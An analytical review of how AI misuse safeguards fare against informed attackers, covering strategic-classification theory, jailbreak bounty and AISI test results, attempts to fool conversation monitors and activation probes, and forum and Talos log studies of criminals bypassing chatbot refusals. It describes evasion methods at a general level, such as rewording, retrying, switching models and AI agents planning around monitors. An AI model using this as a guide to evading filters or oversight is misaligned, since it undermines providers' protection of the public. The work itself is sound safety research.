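Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume more cautious people, who change their features only if they would then pass under every rule in the announced set. For example, if a firm says that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, candidates who are good at only one have to prepare for both, and some will decide that is too much work. Hikri and Rosenfeld found that a moderate amount of ambiguity worked best, because a larger set of possible rules deters more gaming but also deters qualified people who need to make some effort to pass.

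Planning for the worst case makes sense for a candidate who gets one interview, but a misuser who can retry without penalty has little reason to do it. Ambiguity would therefore probably deter the misuser much less.

### When people know only the old rules

People may also know how a classifier used to work but not how it works now. University applicants, for instance, can often look up last year's admission scores. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a defender who faces people one at a time and can change the classifier between them. Each person knows all the past classifiers and responds to a weighted average of them.

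γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how slowly people forget. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that came after it. If γ is 0.9, the latest rule has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. As the history gets longer, the sum of these weights approaches 1/(1−γ), which is 10 in this example. If γ is close to 0, people consider only the latest rule.

The other symbol, k_in, is the largest number of starting points from which people can end up with the same features. If 50 kinds of applicants could all submit identical applications, k_in would be at least 50.

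Shao and colleagues proved that hiding the current rule can multiply the defender's worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1−γ) in some situations and by about k_in in others. They also found a method that limits the multiplier to roughly the product of these two factors, but nobody knows whether both factors can apply in full at once.

The factor 1/(1−γ) comes from people following an outdated rule. For example, a university might reward one course for many years, then switch to rewarding another that is a better test. If γ is 0.9, the new rule takes seven rounds to outweigh the old one. Until then, good applicants keep taking the old course, and the university wrongly rejects them.

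The factor k_in arises because the defender sees people's features only after any changes. If people leave their features as they are when no change would help, a defender who wrongly rejects someone can see what kind of person it was and correct the rule. If people change their features anyway, up to k_in kinds of people look the same afterwards, and the defender may learn nothing from the mistake.

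These results depend on several assumptions, some of which fit AI misuse badly:

- **A perfect rule exists.** Some rule would classify everyone correctly if everyone knew it and responded to it. This puts a limit on the number of mistakes, which hiding the rule then multiplies. Without a perfect rule the mistakes never stop, and how many more hiding would cause is an open question. A misuse filter often has no perfect rule, because a security company and a criminal can send exactly the same request.
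- **The defender learns the right answer.** After each decision, the defender finds out whether it was correct. An AI provider seldom learns what a user did with an answer.
- **The defender does not randomise.** The worst case involves an adversary who can predict the next rule and send the very person it will misjudge. Random choices would make this harder, but nobody has worked out how much they would reduce the number of mistakes.
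- **People may change without gaining anything.** If they never do, the factor k_in disappears, but 1/(1−γ) remains. When the rule is hidden, though, people will often make useless changes because they can't tell that they are useless.

Once the defender is using the perfect rule, people who don't deserve to pass can't, whatever they believe about the rule. The only remaining mistakes are rejections of people who deserved to pass but followed an old rule. So if a provider replaces a filter after a leak, misusers who rely on the leaked description may fail. The risk, according to the theory, is that the new filter will also reject honest users who had learned to work with the old one.

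### Choosing the rule at random

A defender can publish everything and still leave people uncertain by making some decisions at random. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020), the defender publishes a probability of acceptance for each score.

For example, the provider could reject everyone with a score below 4, accept everyone above 6, and raise the chance of acceptance steadily in between. Each point of padding would then add 50 percentage points to an applicant's chance. That increase is worth 1, the same as the cost of a point of padding, so nobody has a reason to pad. The provider wrongly accepts some attackers with scores between 4 and 5 and wrongly rejects some genuine applicants with scores between 5 and 6. Each group makes up 2.5% of all applicants, so 5% of decisions are wrong.

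A fixed threshold of 7 made no mistakes, but a fifth of applicants had to spend effort worth, on average, half the value of passing. Braverman and Garg measure efficiency as accuracy minus this wasted effort by qualified people. By that measure, the threshold scores 90% (100% minus 10%) and the random rule scores 95%. They proved that, under fairly simple assumptions about the effort needed to change features, the most efficient rule always leaves people with no reason to change theirs.

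The random rule is hard to sustain, however. Since nobody pads, the provider can trust the scores and could eliminate the remaining mistakes by quietly accepting everyone above 5 and no one else. If applicants expect this, they start padding again. Braverman and Garg suggest giving the defender less precise information, which removes the temptation to switch rules. In some of their examples, a defender with noisy scores is more accurate than one with exact scores, because the noise makes gaming less worthwhile.

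*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the idea to classifiers that use many features. The defender publishes a mixture of rules and draws one at random for each decision. The best mixture never does worse than the best single rule, because a mixture can give all its weight to one rule. It helps most when gaming is moderately difficult, so that people can beat either of two rules but not both. In simulations with data on card fraud, credit and house prices, mixtures of two rules were more accurate than the best single rule by 13, 8 and 15 percentage points respectively, at the most favourable level of difficulty for each dataset. When gaming was very easy or very difficult, the mixtures had no advantage.

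Geary and Gouk also tested secrecy. At first, a hidden single rule did at least as well as the published mixture, and much better on two of the datasets. But in the card fraud data, it lost its advantage once the simulated people had pooled about 100 of its decisions. Learning a real filter's rule would probably take more decisions, because the simulated people began with a list of candidate rules that included the right one. The mixture kept most of its advantage because past decisions can't reveal the next random draw.

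In both models, the classifier assesses each person only once, but a misuser may be able to repeat a request. If his wording gets past one of two filters and the provider picks one at random for each request, he has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in five tries. Running both filters on every request would stop him, but it would also block more innocent requests.

### Announcing where enforcement will be

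Police with too few officers to patrol every road must decide whether to reveal where they will be. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) argues that the better choice depends on how hard people are to deter.

Suppose a road has 100 stretches, the police can patrol 20 of them, and the fine for speeding is $200. If drivers don't know where the police are, speeding on any stretch carries an expected fine of $40. A driver who gains $30 per stretch from speeding will then obey the limit everywhere, so the police should keep their locations secret. A driver who gains $50 will speed everywhere if the locations are secret, but will slow down on the 20 patrolled stretches if the police announce them. In general, with police on G of Z stretches, a fine of K and a gain of V per stretch, the police should keep their locations secret if KG/Z is greater than V, and announce them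 if V is between KG/Z and K.

Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning hard may not study at all for a test that could cover anything, so the school should tell them exactly what will be on it. A vaguer standard works better for students who learn more easily, because they will then study the whole subject.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) argue in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that police can also concentrate enforcement at certain times. The driver who gains $50 by speeding slows down only if his chance of a fine is above 25%, so a constant 20% never deters him. With the same number of officers, the police could raise the chance to about 27% on three randomly chosen days out of four and announce the days. He would then slow down on those days. Eeckhout and colleagues found support for their model in Belgian police data on speeding.

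A provider with few reviewers faces a similar choice. If it can check only 2% of suspicious accounts, and misusers are willing to take that risk, it may do better to announce that it checks every account flagged for biological weapons. But misusers may then switch to a kind of misuse that the provider does not check, whereas drivers who slow down on one stretch of road do not have to make up for it on the next. The announcement therefore makes most sense when the kind of misuse being checked is much more harmful than the others.

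### How misuse differs from loans and exams

A misuser who changes a request to get past a filter may make the answer less useful to him, whereas someone who opens an extra credit card to improve a credit score still gets the same loan. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer who can get past a spam filter by removing a malware link from his message, but the message is then useless to him. Any such loss of usefulness reduces what a misuser gains by gaming a filter. A filter is hardest to game when it detects something the misuser cannot do without, much as the manipulation-aware formulas in Kenya relied on behaviour that was hard to fake. It is easy to game if a reworded request gets an equally harmful answer.

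The standard model also assumes that each person bears the full cost of gaming alone, but in practice people share what they learn. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Ghalme and colleagues describe a German campaign that collected people's credit records to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. Suppose finding a way past a filter costs 20 and using it costs 0.5, while passing is still worth 2. Nobody would search alone, but if 14 people split the cost of the search, each would face a total cost of about 1.93. A safety margin based on what gaming costs one person will be too small once the method spreads.

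Passing may also be worth far more to some misusers than to others. In the worked example, an attacker who values access at 20 would find it worthwhile to pad his record from 0 to 10. No published threshold would keep him out without also rejecting almost every genuine applicant.

Some misusers can test a filter as often as they like. If a hidden threshold lies between 0 and 10, seven tests are enough to locate it to within 0.1, because each test halves the remaining range. Filters that read text are much more complicated and would take many more tests, but secrecy still protects them only while testing is slow or causes the tester losses, for example through bans or charges. If the average loss is 0.3 per test, seven tests lose the tester 2.1, which is more than an ordinary applicant gains by passing.

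In most of these models, a rule's quality is the share of people it classifies correctly. This measure suits a bank, which can absorb a few bad loans if most of its decisions are right. A filter against weapons requests could classify 99.9% of requests correctly and still fail if it lets through a single seriously dangerous one.

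## Laboratory tests of AI safeguards against informed attackers

The simplest way to test a misuse filter is to run it on a collection of recorded attacks and count how many it blocks. Suppose it blocks 990 out of 1,000. If misusers picked attacks from the collection at random, only 1% of their requests would get through, but a misuser who tries them all will find the ten that work and then use only those. He may also invent a new attack, since the collection contains only attacks that people developed against earlier defences.

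Security researchers use adaptive attackers, who design each attempt around the defence being tested. In 2025, researchers found that many published defences failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

Developers often combine the two methods. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that had worked in earlier rounds of testing, then ran new automated attacks. Developers repeat old jailbreaks to check that known weaknesses are still fixed, but they can only find other weaknesses with new attacks.

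### Knowledge, attempts and budget

Some testers know little more about a safeguard than an ordinary user does, while others get inside information. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of the models OpenAI uses as safety monitors. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately.

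Few leaks would reveal as much as attackers are told in this kind of test, so a safeguard that survives it does not depend on secrecy. But the test does not show how much each piece of information helped. The Kenyan phone experiment compared secret and disclosed versions of the same rule. Tests of AI safeguards seldom make this comparison, so they rarely show how many hours a leaked document would save an attacker.

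The number of attempts also affects whether an attacker succeeds. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, according to which attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a 7% chance per try would produce that result.

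Attackers also differ in skill. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, gave two automated attackers the same 100 harmful cybersecurity tasks, with a model called Beam as the target. With up to 256 requests per task, the older attacker succeeded on 54 tasks and the newer one on 84. The newer one had succeeded on 50 tasks after 30 requests per task, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported 50% instead of 84%.

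Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. When a researcher presented what looked like dangerous output from Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of it had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already public, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, based partly on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks and how broadly, according to SecurityBrief UK.

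### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers. The researchers train two classifiers on these examples, one to check users' requests and another to check the protected model's answers as it writes them. When a new threat appears, they can revise the list and retrain the classifiers.

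The filters were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a subject. These jailbreaks worried the researchers most because a person without expertise would need reliable help with many separate steps to make a weapon.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One participant appeared to succeed, but only because Anthropic had installed the filter incorrectly. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* later mentioned one universal jailbreak from a bounty programme, presumably in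 a different round of testing.

The prototype refused far more requests than later versions and was too strict for general use. The researchers then trained a more practical version, which raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. In an automated test, this version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. People had spent thousands of hours failing to break the prototype, but the practical version had passed only the automated test.

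In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers and three newer systems. The researchers counted a flaw as high-risk if exploiting it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Running cost (previous = 100) |
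|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The single classifier reads each answer together with the request, whereas the previous generation checked them separately. The two-stage system saves computation by running a lightweight classifier on everything and sending only about a tenth of the traffic to a better one. In the final version, the first stage adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations that the main model has already made.

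Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and needed 30 hours to find its only high-risk flaw. The apparent large improvement over the previous generation could be due to chance. At that generation's rate, testers would find three or four flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together provide somewhat better evidence, with eight flaws in 993,000 attempts compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, although Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through.

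The reduction in wrongly blocked requests is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the previous-generation system in their own comparison refused only 0.073%. The fall in running costs is much larger and does not depend on a handful of flaws.

Bounty results also depend on who takes part. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the classifiers before deployment.

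Getting past a filter can make a model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions right. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kinds that had worked on the previous generation, its score fell to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Guessing would have scored about 25%. Someone who used these attacks to misuse the model would therefore get much less accurate answers. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

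### How long experts need

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The effort required had risen sharply in some cases. Between two leading systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

These two times measure different things, because the tester who needed 10 minutes used a weakness that was already public, while the one who needed seven hours had to develop a new attack. Seven hours is how long the first person needed to find a way through. If that person shares the method, others may need only minutes until the provider fixes the weakness. Some of the increase may also reflect differences between the two systems' developers rather than progress over time.

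Protection also varies a lot within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that breaking a model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI found similar gaps between providers and attributed them mainly to how much effort each company puts into its safeguards. More capable models were not much harder to attack, and differences in capability explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness.

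Open-weight models are even harder to protect because users can cheaply remove their trained refusals, and the developer cannot fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does the searching, the cost of an attack depends less on expert hours and more on the number of requests and the price of computing. Sending many requests also gives the provider more chances to notice the attacker. GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, so failed attempts that lead to a flag could make later ones harder, an effect that a test of the filter alone doesn't measure.

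### Rewriting conversations to fool a monitor

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) presents about 6,200 artificial transcripts for testing software that monitors long conversations. The transcripts show AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In some, a user pursues a harmful goal through a series of requests, and in others an outsider plants a harmful instruction in something the agent reads. The set also includes harmless conversations and ones in which the agent refuses to help.

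Most of the monitors were language models that read a transcript as it unfolded and scored it for signs of harm. One that judged the agent's own actions caught 94% of the conversations with harmful users and more than 99% of those with planted instructions. But it achieved these rates with false alarms allowed in up to 10% of harmless conversations, which would be far too many for a large provider to block or have people review. With false alarms limited to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat could not operate.

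The monitors were also bad at judging when the harm began. With harmful users, even the best monitor timed its first alarm correctly, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm, in only half of the conversations. Most mistimed alarms came too early, often while the agent was still doing preparatory work. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as it reached the first harmful step.

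Pramod and colleagues then ran a small test in which a language model, Gemma 4, played the adversary. For each threat, they gave it 40 harmful conversations that a monitor had caught. Gemma could change the wording up to five times, and after each failure it was told where the monitor had raised the alarm and why. A rewrite counted as a success only if it kept the harm and got past the monitor in at least two of three runs.

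| Monitor | Successes with planted instructions | Successes with harmful users |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the whole conversation | 5 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Judges the agent's actions | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Judges actions, set to allow 10% false alarms | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

No new successes came after the second attempt. In earlier trials, Gemma could rewrite whole conversations freely, but 30% to 60% of them were no longer harmful afterward. With a second model, the share was 50% to 80%. Disguising a harmful conversation without making it harmless was evidently difficult for both models.

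These results are weak evidence of how often a determined person would succeed. The transcripts were fixed, so the adversary could reword a conversation but could not change what the agent had done. A real attacker who failed could start again with a different plan. Gemma had written the agents' side of the conversations, and it may have been poor at finding wording unlike its own. The samples were also small, so 5 successes out of 40 are compatible with a true success rate of 4% to 27%, and 0 out of 40 with a rate as high as 9%.

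Pramod and colleagues mention two other 2026 studies in which attackers did much better. In SLEIGHT-Bench, half of the 40 attacks escaped a monitor in all ten trials. In the other study, by Hills and colleagues, at least 65% of attacks succeeded. In both, the AI agent was itself the adversary and could plan its actions around the monitor. A person directing an agent has less control than an adversarial agent does but more than Gemma had, so the person's success rate might lie in between.

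### Monitors that read activations

While a language model processes and generates text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise signs of harm in them. Running a probe takes much less computation than having a second language model read the text, because the probe reuses activations the main model has already computed. Users cannot see the activations, but they can still learn something about the probe from whether a request goes through.

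Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI described a probe for cybersecurity misuse in November 2026. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the same text. The researchers had set both to flag no more than 5% of harmless conversations in a separate sample. The probe raised a false alarm in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. It reduced the system's output by 0.6% when run on an extra graphics processor, and by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users when run on one already in use.

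The comparison with Kimi K3 probably makes the probe look better than it is. An automated judge determined which passages were harmful, and the probe was trained on more than a million of that judge's labels, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. The researchers also excluded passages that the judge could not clearly classify, which are likely to be the hardest for any monitor. On a different set of short, isolated requests, three language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

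To test whether the probe could stop jailbreaks, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, and recorded which ones the probe flagged. Shade had succeeded in 8.27% of attempts on Beam without the probe. Counting all flagged attacks as blocked lowered the success rate to 0.56%. Shade had adapted its attacks to Beam's existing safeguards but had received no feedback from the probe, so the attacks were a fixed test set for the probe.

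The probe also reduced the number of harmful tasks on which at least one attack succeeded undetected, from 77 to 16 of the 88. If each new attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success, a misuser would have a 43% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, even if he learned nothing from earlier ones. The probe would offer much better protection if the provider banned him after the first few alarms.

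### AI-content detectors and watermarks

A person who wants to pass off AI-written text as human may need to know only that a detector exists, not how it works, because he can alter the text before anyone checks it. Bengio and colleagues warn that relatively simple processing can remove or degrade watermarks and similar signals. People can also forge these signals, which could make genuine material look AI-generated.

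In a 2023 test, Krishna and colleagues used a program to reword AI-generated text while keeping its meaning. With false alarms on 1% of human-written texts, DetectGPT, a detector that does not need a watermark, caught 70.3% of the original AI-generated texts but only 4.6% of the reworded ones. Detectors and language models have changed a lot since then, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

The user loses little by rewording here, because a fake review is just as useful in different words. In contrast, some successful attacks on the weapons filters made the model much worse at science, and free rewriting in the monitoring test often removed the harm.

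Krishna and colleagues also tested a detector that is harder to defeat by rewording. The provider stores everything its model writes and compares suspicious texts with those records. This caught between 80% and 97% of the reworded texts, again with about 1% false alarms. Someone who knows about the records would have to change the text much more heavily or switch to a model they don't cover, such as an open-weight model, because they contain only one provider's output.

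### Testers who could not go elsewhere

All the testers had a reason to keep attacking the same system. Anthropic's bounty hunters could not earn the reward by breaking another company's chatbot, and AISI's experts were there to test particular systems. A real misuser facing seven hours of work to break one system can look for another that takes 10 minutes. The tests exclude such displacement by design, although AISI's figures suggest that misusers could often find an easier system to attack.

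The tests also do not show when a misuser would give up. If all 405 people invited to Anthropic's first test took part, they spent an average of about 12 hours each. These invited participants could win up to $15,000. A fraudster might expect to earn more or less than that, and he could lose his account each time he fails. Automated attackers such as Gemma and Shade do not show how long a person would persist, because they keep trying until they succeed or reach a limit the researchers set.

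A test can make a safeguard look weaker or stronger than it would be in practice. Expert testers can defeat filters that would stop most casual users at the first refusal. But a well-funded group may keep going for months after a test would end, and it can share what it learns or buy new accounts.

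## Forum studies and provider reports on people who misuse AI

On cybercrime forums, people discuss what they do when a chatbot refuses their requests. Unlike laboratory testers, they are not paid to keep trying. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied these discussions using CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They searched it for AI-related words and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

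Two researchers labelled 3,203 of the threads by hand, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. Only 600 of the 3,203 came from random samples. A language model flagged the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted coding, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant. Hughes and colleagues warn that these threads alone would give a misleading picture of what forum users do with AI. Their study can therefore show what users complained about, tried and offered for sale, but not what share of users did each.

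### Bypasses that last about a week

Forum users had some early success with jailbreaks, but from late 2024 they grew frustrated. Working methods had become hard to find, and most lasted only a few days or a week. Many users said that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had weaker safeguards than its American competitors.

The figure comes from users' posts, not from timing the bypasses, so it covers only methods that users discussed. Police and security companies read the same forums, and a provider probably learns of a shared method sooner than of one kept within a small group. Private bypasses may therefore last much longer than a week.

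Short-lived bypasses are also a bigger burden for misusers who work alone than for those in groups. Suppose finding a new bypass takes seven hours, about what an expert needed against one of the best-protected systems AISI tested, and the bypass then works for five days. A lone scammer would spend most of a working day finding each new bypass, while members of a group of 20 who split the work would spend 21 minutes each.

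Forum users then began sharing established jailbreaks for open-weight models. These jailbreaks keep working, but the models took a lot of computing power to run, and users found them slower and much less useful than the leading chatbots.

Misusers could also try "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as unrestricted and often as specially trained for crime. Many people asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these products helped novices learn or build working tools. In 2024 the apparent developers of one product conceded that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work as well or better. Interest in Dark AI had been falling since early that year.

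### The case for friction

Hughes and colleagues are critical of much of the AI industry, but they conclude that its safeguards are useful even when people can get past them fairly easily. They argue that a bypass that works once is enough for someone who wants a single harmful answer, but someone who wants to run hundreds of fake accounts or sell an automated service needs a method that works every day, and finding a new one each week may cost more than the business earns. They compare this with earlier campaigns against cybercrime, in which each closure seemed futile but together they made cybercrime more expensive and harder to expand.

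The best evidence from these sources concerns fake nude images. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for an AI-generated nude picture of a real person, or $75 for 90. Customers would have had little reason to pay if mainstream image generators had made such pictures on request. In early 2026 one mainstream generator, the Grok chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people on request with very few restrictions, so untrained users could do what had previously taken a specialist.

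Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of these services to measure how well safeguards work. This seems worth doing, but competition between sellers and cheaper computing would also bring prices down. At a dollar, almost anyone could afford the result once a few specialists had done the difficult part, a pattern Ekblom described in 1997.

The argument is weaker for hacking. Most criminals on these forums already relied on ready-made scripts, and novices got little out of AI even when it answered them. Skilled users mainly wanted help with ordinary programming, which misuse filters aren't meant to block. Even with much weaker safeguards, AI might have changed hacking very little in these years.

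Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and analysed another 575 by hand. From January 2026, Claude became a standard programming tool on the forums, much as it did in ordinary software companies. Jailbreaks were still in demand but had become more elaborate, which suggests that the companies' countermeasures were having some effect. But in the second quarter of 2026, one user was still sharing a bypass that supposedly worked for most requests.

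### Accounts, bans and watermarks

To keep using a service after a ban, a misuser needs at least a new account. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts. They also found forum users asking for help evading chatbot bans, as users had long done with social media bans. Replacement accounts can be cheap. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, quote a seller who in June 2025 asked $80 for a Google account with an AI subscription that normally cost $250 a month.

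Many buyers in this trade had reached their usage limits or wanted a cheaper premium account, so the size of the trade does not show how many people return after a ban.

Buyers also risk losing their money. After January 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams on the forums, mostly fake offers of access to Claude. A banned user who is cheated can hardly go to the police, so he may pay several times before he gets a working account.

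Requests and offers to remove the watermarks that mainstream AI models add to images also increased in 2026. Buyers do not need to know how a watermark works if they can find someone who does. Hughes and colleagues give no prices or success rates, so it is hard to tell how much protection the watermarks still provided.

Some users also adapted to other companies' checks. Forum users increasingly discussed how to hide that one operator ran many automated accounts, a practice older than generative AI. People who filled websites with AI-written articles worried about Google's search rankings, especially after an update in March 2024. One said that he now wrote part of each text himself and used ChatGPT only to expand it. This hinders him for longer than a blocked jailbreak would, because he has to do the extra work for every article.

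### Fear of being watched

Dupont and colleagues studied 21 forums, from beginners' boards to communities that vet their members. They worked with Flare Systems, a company that collects posts from such forums. A search for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads. The researchers kept 163 conversations with 1,661 contributors, leaving out bare lists of tools and conversations about AI-generated sexual images or automated cryptocurrency trading.

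The table shows how often some of the subjects came up. Dupont and colleagues published only percentages. The approximate counts in the last column assume a total of 250 coded mentions, which is consistent with all of the percentages.

| Subject | Share of mentions | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past safety features | 12.8% | 32 |
| Using ordinary chatbots effectively for crime | 8.8% | 22 |
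| Doubts about AI's real value | 8.8% | 22 |
| AI-written posts making the forums worse | 4.8% | 12 |
| Fear that using AI would expose them | 3.2% | 8 |
| Free access through hacked subscriptions | 2.8% | 7 |

The comments are fairly consistent, though eight mentions are weak evidence about fear. Experienced users assumed that providers watched their conversations, and they agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic helped the police. One advised others to treat every new chat as if they were sitting in a police station. Users usually responded by revealing as little as possible, and some also valued open-weight models for their privacy.

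None of the worried users whom Dupont and colleagues quote said they had given up AI. Their comments show that some people who know about monitoring keep using AI but take more care, which leaves the provider with less to find. Monitoring may still deter others, because anyone who had stopped would have had little reason to join the discussion.

The suspicion extended to tools that no AI company was monitoring. Users worried that criminal chatbots might be traps or might contain hidden code that would steal from them. Deterrence may have spread beyond the safeguard that caused it, although forum users had other good reasons to distrust such products. Of the 27 criminal AI tools mentioned, 21 came up only once or twice, and experienced users dismissed several as scams or as jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots.

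News about a safeguard's strength can also discourage people. When one user offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak, another replied that it would be hard to find, since the developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one. He had learned from Anthropic's bounty that the safeguard was difficult to beat, but not how it worked. Other users shared academic papers on new jailbreaks and discussed whether they would be useful for crime, so at least some published research reaches people who might use it for that purpose.

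Forum users thus had a rough idea of which models had the weakest safeguards, and in both studies they named DeepSeek as one whose safeguards were easy to get past. Yet ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 conversations about legal AI tools in Dupont and colleagues' data, compared with 17 for DeepSeek and 12 for Claude. Users evidently cared about quality as well as weak safeguards. One complained that a model run on a home computer would never have even 1% of a commercial model's speed, power and depth, but he was writing in June 2025 and probably exaggerating.

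Dupont and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that police could exploit this distrust by flooding the forums with fake AI tools and planting stories about criminals exposed by their use of AI. They also caution that some of the 1,661 contributors may have been security analysts, who pose as criminals and have to post regularly to keep their access.

### A fraud forum where AI seldom comes up

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined nine boards on fraud and hacking on Dread, a large dark web forum. Between February 2018 and January 2026, 50,761 accounts wrote 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments there. Only 1,102 of these posts and comments (0.30%) contained any of the study's AI-related search terms. The hacking board had 62% of them, while the boards on banks and money laundering had eight combined.

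Mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards. By then AI was an ordinary subject on the hacking board, where threads about it attracted no more replies than others.

A keyword search for terms related to jailbreaks, prompt-writing and similar techniques found only 77 matches in eight years. If AI safeguards had been a serious obstacle to these fraudsters, they would probably have talked more about getting round them. Perhaps few of them used AI, or they used it for messages that looked innocent and so triggered no safeguards. A keyword count is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and it leaves out anyone who used a chatbot without mentioning it.

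Sundriyal and colleagues also divided fraud into six stages, such as forging documents and laundering money, and found that 72% of accounts discussed only one. Another 9%, or 4,468 accounts, were active in at least three stages and wrote 48% of all the content. If someone posted a new bypass on the hacking board, these accounts would be the most likely to carry it to the other boards.

### What recovered logs show

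AI coding tools leave records of users' requests on the computers where they run. Talos, Cisco's security research group, recovered such records from people who had been careless with them. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which Talos published in August 2026, reports that most of these users got models to comply without any sophisticated technique, across models and platforms. This is almost the opposite of what Hughes and colleagues concluded about safeguards.

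One Spanish-speaking user asked a model to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, and it refused. He spent a lot of time trying to change its answer, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, his AI agent later copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users. The first model's safeguard had worked as intended, but it did not protect the people whose data he copied. The uncensored model was good enough for his purpose, despite what forum users had said about the quality of such models.

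In another case, the model started refusing only after it had written the basic software for a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic. The user had little programming knowledge, and he seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions already. The refusals still hindered him, because he had to argue with the model each time he needed something fixed. Hughes and colleagues would call this friction, and it may have limited what he could do with the tool.

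The models were also inconsistent, refusing some requests from a Portuguese-speaking user and helping with others that look just as risky. He may have been doing partly legitimate security work. With AI's help, he tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website, but none worked. The website's own defences, rather than the AI safeguard, seem to have protected it.

Talos and the forum study conflict partly because they define success differently. Forum users wanted a method that would remove a model's restrictions for most requests and that other people could copy. The users Talos described each wanted help with a particular project, and they could keep asking until they got it. Much of what they asked for was also what an honest security tester might need. Safeguards that are hard to disable in general can still fail to block individual requests like these.

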